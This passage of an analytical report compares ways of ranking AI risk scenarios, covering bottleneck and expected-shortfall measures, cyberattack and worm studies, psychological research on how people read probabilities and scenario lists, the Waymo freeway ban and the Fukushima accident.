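An assessor can also rank the steps within a scenario. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest to get through. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They used records of past attacks and interviews with experts to estimate how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes. Murray and colleagues report that a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. The DeepMind team then proposed testing how much AI reduces the time, effort and knowledge needed for these stages.

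They reason that AI changes an attack most where it removes the largest obstacle. If finding a software flaw takes 60% of an attacker's budget and researching the target takes 5%, an AI model that halves the cost of finding the flaw saves the attacker six times as much as one that makes the research free.

SaferAI's researchers prefer to identify bottlenecks by each step's chance of failure, which they think will suit more kinds of risk. This can give a different answer from measuring the effort each step takes. Suppose an attacker spends six months writing a tool that almost always works, then an hour sending emails that almost always fail. The tool is the bottleneck if we measure effort, but the emails are if we measure the chance of failure. AI that wrote the tool would lead to more attacks, while AI that improved the emails would make each attack more likely to succeed.

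AI can also change which steps are bottlenecks. In the human experts' estimates for small companies, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at spreading to other machines, while attackers with late-2025 AI failed more often at spreading. A defender who had ranked the steps before AI arrived would have to rank them again.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies a scenario with one clear bottleneck. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and the worst ones destroy data. The hardest part to develop is an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software without anybody clicking on anything. In 2017, somebody leaked such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, others had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which suggests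 that little else had been holding attackers back.

When the DeepMind team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges and only one of the 12 hard ones. The team concluded that AI was mainly making attackers faster. Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

### Reasonable worst cases

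Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because of the harm they could do. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of the two could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is a self-spreading worm. The team favoured attacks that were common in the past, and major worms have been rare since the mid-2000s.

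An assessor who ranks scenarios by harm has to decide how bad a version of each to imagine. The UK government's National Risk Register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. Preparing emergency services for this version is meant to ensure they can also cope with milder ones. The register gives each scenario's likelihood alongside its impact, but officials have already judged probability in deciding what counts as reasonable.

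That cut-off is arbitrary, and choices that are not clearly wrong can produce opposite rankings. If the reasonable worst case for a worm is the worst worm so far, it does $10 billion of damage and ranks below System X's attack on the grid, which does $40 billion. If it is a version of NotPetya without the limits its makers built in, it does $100 billion and ranks above the grid attack.

The UK's experience shows how much can depend on the cut-off. In the 2017 register, officials estimated that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Officials had also allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza in the same register, but because they planned for one worst case of each kind, they prepared mainly for the wrong disease. Using several scenarios for each risk would have made this less likely, although someone would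 still have had to choose the scenarios.

### Reverse stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, a bank assumes a shock, such as a recession, and checks whether it would survive. In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. This resembles a fault tree, except that it starts from ruin, a loss too large to recover from, instead of a particular accident.

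One attack on the grid or one pandemic would ruin an insurer that covered all the damage from System X with $20 billion in reserves. So would 40 ransomware attacks on hospitals in the same year, at $500 million each. If attacks were independent and averaged one every ten years, 40 in one year would be essentially impossible. But if hundreds of hospitals use the same software, criminals could exploit one flaw in all of them. A ranking by share might not show this danger, because its frequency of 0.1 a year describes separate attacks. A ranking by harm would not show it either, because it counts the damage from only one attack.

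A reverse stress test gives no probability, and an imaginative team can find many routes to ruin, so the insurer still has to decide which ones deserve attention. The result also depends on whose ruin the assessor considers. An AI company could survive an epidemic that killed thousands of people if nobody traced it to the company's model, and a lawsuit could ruin the company without doing the public much harm. A regulator would need to define ruin for society, for example as a month in which most hospitals can't treat patients, rather than just accept a developer's list of threats to its own business.

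### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst cases. For System X, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is about $6 billion. An assessor can also calculate how much each scenario contributes to this average, which combines ideas from both rankings. Frequency still matters, but only for scenarios that help make a year one of the worst.

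| Scenario for System X | Share of expected loss | Share of expected shortfall (worst 1% of years) | Harm per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | 2% | $5 million |
| Hospital ransomware | 25% | 12% | $500 million |
| Power-grid attack | 20% | 69% | $40 billion |
| Pandemic | 5% | 17% | $10 trillion |

Each of the last three columns has a different scenario at the top.

Expected shortfall needs a cut-off too. If the assessor looks at the worst 0.01% of years instead of the worst 1%, the pandemic's share rises to about 70% and overtakes the grid attack's. Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than expected loss, because the grid attack and the pandemic account for about $5 billion of the roughly $6 billion, and both are too rare for anybody to have measured how often they happen. If the pandemic were ten times as likely as estimated, expected shortfall would rise to about $15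 billion.

### Choosing safeguards

Suppose System X's developer can afford only one of three safeguards, each of which would halve the frequency of a different scenario. The developer could defend any of the three, because each has the largest effect on a different measure. Payment checks would reduce the expected loss by $50 million a year but barely change the expected shortfall. Blocking requests about electricity control systems would reduce the expected loss by $20 million a year and the expected shortfall by about $2 billion. Vetting users who ask about dangerous pathogens would reduce the expected loss by $5 million a year and the expected shortfall by about $500 million, but it would halve the chance of the worst disaster.

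The choice is easier when one safeguard works against several scenarios. For example, preventing criminals from stealing the model could reduce all four risks. The choice is also easy for a system like Y, because its only scenario ranks first by both share of the risk and size of harm.

The research on cyberattacks leads to a similar choice. A government focused on where AI had raised losses by the largest factor in SaferAI's models would start with phishing, and might pay for email filters and checks on changed bank details. A government worried about the largest single attack would test AI models before release for the ability to write elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and superforecasters about two ways to reduce the risk from worms: keeping models behind safeguards, and giving defenders access four months before everybody else. The median respondent in both groups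 thought each measure would help, compared with releasing a model that anyone could download and use without safeguards. But each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed a lot about how much the measures would help.

A regulator could combine the rankings by setting a separate limit on the frequency of the most harmful scenarios, then letting developers reduce the rest of the risk in whichever order is cheapest. She would have to decide which scenarios count as the most harmful, but she could do that without knowing exactly how likely each one is.

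### How stable the rankings are

A ranking by harm doesn't change when estimates of frequency change. System X's pandemic remains the most harmful scenario whether it happens once in a thousand years or once in a billion. It would still rank first even if the damage estimate were off by a factor of 100. But the ranking can change when somebody describes a worse version of another scenario, as the worm example shows.

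Shares are more sensitive to frequency. If the pandemic happens once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million, its share of the expected loss rises from 5% to 34%, level with fraud. If it happens once in 10,000 years, its share is 84%. Few assessors could confidently rule out any of these frequencies.

The order can depend on how the assessor summarises her uncertainty. Suppose she knows that fraud costs about $100 million a year. Her median estimate for the pandemic is $10 million a year, with a 90% range from $100,000 to $1 billion that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In a Monte Carlo simulation, fraud will come first in about four rounds out of five. But a ranking by average puts the pandemic first, because a few enormous draws raise its average to about $500 million. The human experts' estimates for ransomware were skewed in the same way, with a mean above the middle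 half of the distribution. An assessor should report both the averages and how often each scenario came first.

Importance measures can also be unstable. If the engineer in the records example fails to act 10% of the time instead of 2%, she overtakes the software on Fussell-Vesely importance, 0.66 to 0.31. The agent's attempt also moves from last to first in the ranking by risk achievement worth, although its own probability hasn't changed.

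The reviewers of Rasmussen's reactor study trusted its ranking of accidents more than its overall probability. This makes sense when the same mistake affects every scenario, because the order stays the same even if the total is wrong. By contrast, the typical expert and the typical superforecaster agreed with Halstead and Righetti on the rough size of the risk from worms, but there was much more disagreement about how willing states would be to release one and how capable mid-level hackers were. Two people could arrive at the same total while one attributed most of it to states and the other to criminals, and they would want different safeguards.

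## What regulators and the public understand from each

The criticism that a risk level is opaque is partly a claim about what readers understand, which psychologists can test. They can show people the same risk as a word, a number, a story or a list, then ask how likely it seems and what they would do about it. Most of the relevant experiments deal with climate change, medicine or everyday risks, and each of these formats has problems.

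### Words for probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses seven standard phrases to express probabilities. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "virtually certain" means above 99%. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study in which about 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences containing these phrases and gave the probability they thought each sentence conveyed.

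One IPCC sentence said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority of participants gave a figure above 90%, and most took the phrase to mean around 70%. That implies about a 30% chance that the prediction was wrong, at least three times what the IPCC meant. When a phrase described a low probability, people gave figures that were too high.

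Other participants saw the numerical range next to each phrase. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, this raised the share of people who read the phrases as the IPCC intended from 27% to 40%, and doubled the share for the most extreme phrases. Most people still misread the phrases, and one of the researchers thought their opinions about the climate were influencing how they read them.

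Readers also interpret the same word differently. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the IPCC for recommending "unlikely" over positive phrases such as "a small probability". Both phrases can describe the same probability, but "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen.

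AI developers who conclude that risk is "low" or "very low" should expect similar misunderstandings, because catastrophes are presumed improbable and small probabilities are the ones people overestimated. The IPCC's scale wouldn't help much, because its lowest phrase covers every probability below 1% and so doesn't distinguish 1 in 200 from 1 in a million. "Low risk" may be even harder to interpret than "unlikely", since the reader has to guess both how much harm the developer has in mind and how probable it is.

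Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range beside a phrase, such as "likely (65%–75%)", when the evidence supports it. An AI developer could similarly write "low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)". Another approach is to fit the definitions to how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that people understood definitions chosen this way better than the official ones.

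### Numbers with a range

A developer might worry that people will trust it less if it publishes a wide range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure on a subject such as migration, and others also read that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Paper Summary*, points out that people should be less confident in a number once they learn that it is uncertain.

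Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) later tested the same question on COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. Their first study included 10,519 people from several countries. They found that a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the statistic but not in its source.

These results are a good reason to print a range beside an AI risk level, though they come from figures that officials can measure fairly well. Readers who see a chance of an epidemic "between 0.001% and 0.1% a year" may decide, often correctly, that the assessor is guessing. The experiments also measured trust, which is different from understanding. A reader can fully trust a figure of 0.5% a year without knowing whether it is high enough to worry about.

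### Stories that seem too likely

Scenarios cause a different problem, because a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one. Logically, it has to be the other way round. Two things can't both happen more often than one of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people often judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

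They also asked 245 Canadian students and 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to forecast events in the following year. Some estimated the probability of an outcome, while others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

| Readers | Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Cause added | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
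| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes the flood | 3.1% |

The forecasters gave the break in relations more than three times the probability when the question included an invasion, even though many of them used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people first judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause had already happened. That probability may be high, and it raises their estimate for the whole story.

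Each participant in this experiment saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction. A regulator reading an AI risk assessment may also see only the detailed version. "A terrorist uses an AI model to design a virus and releases it at an airport" could seem more probable to her than "somebody starts an epidemic" would have. The insurance underwriters in Carpenter and colleagues' proposal, who would put probabilities on detailed stories of catastrophe, could make the same mistake.

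Stories can also distort comparisons between kinds of disaster. An attack that requires four steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 66% of the time. If a system has ten independent parts, each with a 10% chance of failing during the year, and any one failure would cause an accident, the chance of an accident that year is 65%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will tend to overestimate the likelihood of the attack relative to that of the accident, because each step of the attack is likely, while each way the accident could happen is unlikely.

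People commit the fallacy even when money is at stake. In a game with a $25 prize, 65% of players bet on a sequence of dice rolls that was identical to another option except for one extra roll at the start. The longer sequence could win only if the shorter one would have won too. But when the researchers showed another group that argument alongside a bad argument for the longer sequence, 76% picked the good one.

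People also do better with frequencies than with probabilities. An assessor could therefore ask, "In how many of the next 1,000 years would you expect an epidemic this large? In how many of those would a terrorist have used AI to cause it?" The second answer can't sensibly be larger than the first. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was possible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

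### Lists of causes

A list can raise a judged probability without telling any story. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Breaking a description into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support, and the parts don't have to be new to the reader. Suppose "a serious AI accident this year" has a support of 2 and "no serious accident" has a support of 8, so a reader puts the chance of an accident at 20%. If a list of possible causes raises the support for an accident to 3, her estimate rises to 27%. If a developer's list of ways its safeguards could prevent an accident instead raises the support for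 "no serious accident" to 12, her estimate falls to 14%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the effect among doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half were given a list that named three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" received 69% in total, although together they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

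It isn't clear which group of doctors was closer to the truth, since the longer list may have reminded those who saw it of diseases they would have overlooked. Another of the experiments showed a definite error. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a patient with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, so the average probabilities should have added up to no more than 100%, but they added up to 164%.

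Lists can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned four other diagnoses as well, 32% did.

The effect on judged probability was even larger in *Auditor Probability Judgments*, where splitting one explanation into four more than doubled how likely it seemed to experienced auditors from large accounting firms. Across four experiments with 1,115 people, *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* found that estimates were also higher when the examples in a description were varied than when they were similar. An assessor who names a fraud, a blackout and an epidemic may therefore alarm readers more than one who names three kinds of fraud, even if the total risk is the same.

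### Lists with probabilities

*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) is the closest test of how people respond to a total risk compared with a list of its sources. In an online study, 376 people read that everybody had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea caused all the infections. A second read a list of seven kinds that caused them, and a third read the same list with a probability for each kind, adding up to 58%. Participants then answered on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

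| What the group read, besides the total of 58% | Average judged likelihood |
|---|---|
| One cause | 56.2 |
| Seven causes | 61.1 |
| Seven causes, each with its probability | 47.9 |

Compared with the group that read about one cause, people who saw the bare list thought the infection was more likely, by 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), as support theory predicts. Those who saw the list with probabilities thought it was less likely, by 0.51 standard deviations. Both effects are moderate. Karmarkar and Kupor think that when people see several small probabilities, they do something closer to averaging them than adding them, even when the total is on the same page.

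The effect also appeared when one cause accounted for nearly all of the risk. In a second experiment, 454 people read about a 70% chance that turmeric would affect the immune system. Splitting this into 67% for one protein and tiny probabilities for five others lowered the judged likelihood from 76.3 to 71.6 (d = 0.34). It made little difference whether the effect on the immune system was good or bad, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result.

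If assessors publish the total risk and the scenarios together, the breakdown could make the total seem smaller to a regulator. Karmarkar and Kupor found that mentioning an additional, improbable cause of an event can lower people's estimates of its likelihood, even though the extra cause makes the event more likely. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by adding improbable scenarios to its report, without saying anything false.

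However, the experiments used probabilities of 58% to 70%, and the effect may be different for a risk of 0.5% a year. A slider without numbers can show that the groups' beliefs differed, but not which group's were the most accurate. In later experiments in the series, the effect could change what information people looked for and what they decided, so it isn't only due to how people use sliders.

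### Stories against statistics

A regulator or campaigner who wants people to act may care more about which format persuades than about which produces accurate beliefs. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what they intended to do. Freling and colleagues found in a 2020 meta-analysis that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat to their health, and less persuasive when they were not.

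Stories should be especially persuasive on a subject like AI catastrophes. But that is a disadvantage if a story persuades a regulator to act on a scenario that accounts for a thousandth of the risk. These meta-analyses also compared stories with statistics as evidence for a message, whereas a regulator reads a risk assessment to decide whether to allow a product.

### Waymo's crash rate and California's freeway ban

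In November 2026, a regulator had to deal with a good overall safety record and a worrying scenario at the same time. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had published data on 271 million miles of driving through June. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier study by IIHS, an independent body, covered about 50 million driverless miles and reached a similar conclusion.

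On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on 5 November. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. But similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and attempted fixes. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint about "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

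The crash data and the ban are consistent with each other. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, so the 82% reduction doesn't measure how its cars compare with human drivers there. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate. Even if a car had injured a road worker, one more crash among the roughly 180 in Waymo's data would have left the reduction at 82%. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% less so.

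The scenario helped the department more than the overall rate did because it showed which part of the service to stop, so Waymo could continue offering more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The department also knew what evidence to ask for, and it will keep the restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The case does not show that officials or the public misunderstood the 82%, or that they would have acted differently if Waymo had presented it another way. It also does not show that the ban made anyone safer, since some passengers may have switched to human drivers, who are more likely to crash. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the crash figures should be read with caution because Waymo's software keeps changing, and that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.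 By that standard, someone could understand the 82% and still think it too low.

Waymo doesn't treat the figure as proof that its cars are safe enough either, and says it determines this before release with a safety case. AI developers would have even less evidence, because they have no past catastrophes to count.

### Testing AI risk statements

None of these experiments asked regulators to judge a statement about AI risk. The doctors, auditors and forecasters made the same kinds of mistake as everybody else, so regulators probably would too. But regulators may know more about the subject than the participants did, have longer to read, and be able to ask the developer questions. Applying the results to them involves a good deal of guesswork.

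A direct test could use two invented AI models with the same expected loss, like Systems X and Y. Researchers would randomly assign regulators and members of the public to read about one of the models in one of five formats: a grade, a number, a number with a range, a list of scenarios, or a total with its scenarios. For some readers in each group, they would make the true risk ten times higher.

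The readers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe, decide whether to allow the model's release, and divide a fixed budget between safeguards. Their release decisions would show whether they had noticed the tenfold difference in risk, and their budgets would show whether they knew where the danger came from.

The researchers would need about 60 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the flea experiment (d = 0.51), and about 140 per format for the smaller effect in the turmeric experiment. They could easily recruit that many members of the public, but few countries have hundreds of officials who work on AI risk. Each official could instead assess several invented models, in a different format each time.

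The criticism that overall risk levels are opaque would gain support if people who read only a grade or a number divided the budget the same way for X and Y, while people who read the scenarios spent it on the right safeguards. It would support keeping the overall level if people who read only scenarios were no more likely to refuse a model when the risk was ten times higher.

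## What a list of scenarios leaves out

Assessors of a real AI model can list only the scenarios they thought of and chose to model. If they calculate the total risk from that list, they treat the risk from everything else as zero. Researchers who invent a model for an experiment can avoid this problem because they can decide every way in which it might cause harm.

Other fields have this problem too, but usually to a lesser degree. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to test for it. AI assessors have nothing comparable to the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems used to count such harms in medicine. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop them.

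### The car that wouldn't start

In 1978, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published a test of whether people notice what is missing from a list. As *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) explains, they showed one group of college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. The researchers warned all of them that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

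Students who saw a pruned tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The last column shows how large a share that category should have received, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
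| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The third group of students saw a tree without the battery branch, which students with the full tree considered the most common cause. The third group still moved only about 28% of the missing share to "all other problems".

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree, though the samples were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about a subject were also less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

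Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. If trust is the explanation, the students' answers were more reasonable than they look. But a regulator could then be misled in the same way, because it has even more reason to expect a developer to know the main dangers of its own model.

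Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest instead that people begin by giving every item on a list an equal share and then adjust too little. This bias was weaker in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. On this account, a reader who sees three dangers and "other" starts by giving "other" 25%, while a reader who sees 30 dangers and "other" starts at about 3%. A long list could therefore make the unlisted scenarios seem negligible even if the worst scenario was among them.

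### A lower bound on risk

The 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling reached a related conclusion about calculated totals. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. If L is the expected loss from the listed scenarios and U is the expected loss from the unlisted ones, then

total expected loss = L + U ≥ L

because U can't be negative. A list can therefore show that a model is too dangerous, but it can't show that the model is safe enough. Suppose a regulator's limit is $100 million a year. A model whose listed scenarios add up to $120 million fails, whatever else it might do. A model whose listed scenarios add up to $60 million passes only if the unlisted ones add no more than $40 million, and the list contains no information about that.

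Jackson and colleagues therefore think these methods are better for finding the main contributors to risk and comparing safeguards than for setting thresholds or assuring anyone that a model is safe. They also found no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established lists of attack methods.

L is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are, so an assessor could overestimate the risk from the listed scenarios by more than the unlisted ones would add.

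A list of scenarios can also lead an assessor to choose the less effective safeguard. Suppose a model's listed and unlisted scenarios each cause $50 million of harm a year. A filter that recognises the listed attacks halves the harm from listed scenarios but doesn't reduce the rest, so it prevents $25 million of harm. Identity checks on users reduce both kinds of harm by 30%, preventing $30 million. An assessor who looked only at the list would credit the identity checks with $15 million and choose the filter.

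A top-down estimate can include the unlisted scenarios. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled. This rate covers every cause of failure, including those that no engineer foresaw. The engineers of the Teton Dam in the US were certain they had solved its many problems before it collapsed in 1976. The rate would have been a useful warning to them, though it could not have helped them find the fault.

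AI has no record of catastrophes to calculate such a rate from, so a top-down estimate depends on forecasters remembering to allow for what they haven't thought of. A list can make this harder. In a second car experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. A regulator who wants forecasters to allow for scenarios missing from a developer's list should therefore ask for their estimate before showing them the list.

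### Attackers who change routes

Even a good list of scenarios can become outdated once people act on it. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe one likely attack against one set of defences, while real attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other. They may adjust during a single attack that lasts for weeks, and their usual methods also change from month to month.

Suppose 100 criminals a year each try to misuse an AI model once. A listed route works 20% of the time, and an unlisted one works 10% of the time. The criminals all choose the better route, so 20 succeed. The developer then adds a safeguard that cuts success on the listed route to 2%. If nobody changes tactics, two criminals succeed and the risk falls by 90%. If they all switch to the unlisted route, ten succeed and the risk only halves. The safeguard was still worth adding, since it forced the criminals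 onto a worse route, but the list no longer covers any of the successful attacks.

Modellers can include these reactions, for example by simulating attackers and defenders who respond to one another, but this adds more quantities to guess. Frequent updates are simpler, but participants in the workshop doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

People who mean no harm also react to safeguards. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Similarly, a company that trusts its monitoring software might give an AI agent access it would otherwise refuse.

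### Choosing and splitting scenarios

A developer can also leave out a scenario on purpose. Suppose its staff find 20 scenarios and have good safeguards for 12. If the developer publishes only those 12, every statement in its assessment may be true, but the model will seem to the regulator to have good safeguards against every danger. This can happen without dishonesty, because the people who write the list may know most about the dangers they have already worked on.

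A regulator can make it harder for a developer to omit scenarios selectively by adding her own scenarios, or by asking the developer to commit to a rule for choosing them before it knows the results. She can also ask for the discarded scenarios, with reasons. None of these measures would reveal a scenario that the developer's staff deliberately never wrote down and that the regulator hadn't thought of.

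Splitting a hazard into several scenarios can hide it even when the list is complete. A developer can bring a scenario under a limit by dividing it into small enough pieces (see the addition argument). Splitting can also change the ranking. Suppose theft of the model accounts for 30% of the total risk, fraud accounts for 10%, and every other scenario accounts for less. If the developer lists theft separately for ten kinds of thief, at 3% each, fraud moves to the top. The regulator can correct for this by asking how much of the risk would disappear if nobody could steal the model. The answer is 30% however many rows the developer uses. But she has to notice that the ten rows share a cause, which is harder when they have different names and appear in different chapters.

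Splitting a hazard into parts can make it look larger. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees*, their original 1978 article on the car experiments, that dividing one branch into two increased its perceived importance. This fits the unpacking effect seen in doctors and auditors. A developer who wanted to play down a hazard would do better to put a small probability beside each piece, as in the experiment on flea bites.

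### The tsunami at Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began with a scenario that people had considered and set aside. Engineers design a plant to withstand a chosen set of events. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Fukushima's seawalls could protect against a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres. TEPCO, the plant's operator, gives the design heights as 5.4 to 6.1 metres.

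On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power supply, and its emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a wave that reached a height of 14 to 15 metres swept over the seawalls. It flooded electrical equipment and wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators. Five of the six reactors lost all AC power, and the cores of three melted.

In 2002, a Japanese government earthquake research body estimated a 20% chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima. 失敗学会, a Japanese association for the study of failure, reports that TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, used this assessment in March 2008 to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres.

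NAIIC, the commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident, called it "manmade" and said its direct causes were foreseeable. It found that since 2006 both TEPCO, the plant's operator, and the regulator had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, but also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to use in assessing tsunami safety. Both arguments delayed protective measures. The regulator told operators that they didn't need to consider a total loss of power, partly because it considered one so unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification.

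The government held its own inquiry, whose *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) explains why the analysis left out rare tsunamis. Experts estimated probabilities from events with detailed records, which excluded older tsunamis known only from historical documents. They labelled some extreme cases "residual risk" and never examined them in depth.

The 2002 warning was less specific than it seems in hindsight, since the 20% applied to the whole trench. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released about 16 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the warning. Yet the tsunami TEPCO had calculated was about as high as the real one, so defences built for it might well have worked. A listed scenario can be useful without being an accurate prediction, as long as it leads people to prepare for something severe enough.

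### An allowance for unlisted scenarios

The simplest remedy is to add a row for everything else. If the assessor thinks that the listed scenarios account for a share c of the expected loss, then

total expected loss = L / c

If the listed scenarios make up 75% of the total risk, the model with $60 million a year in listed scenarios has a total of $80 million, under the $100 million limit. If they make up only 50%, the total is $120 million, over the limit. The decision now depends on this share, which nobody can measure directly.

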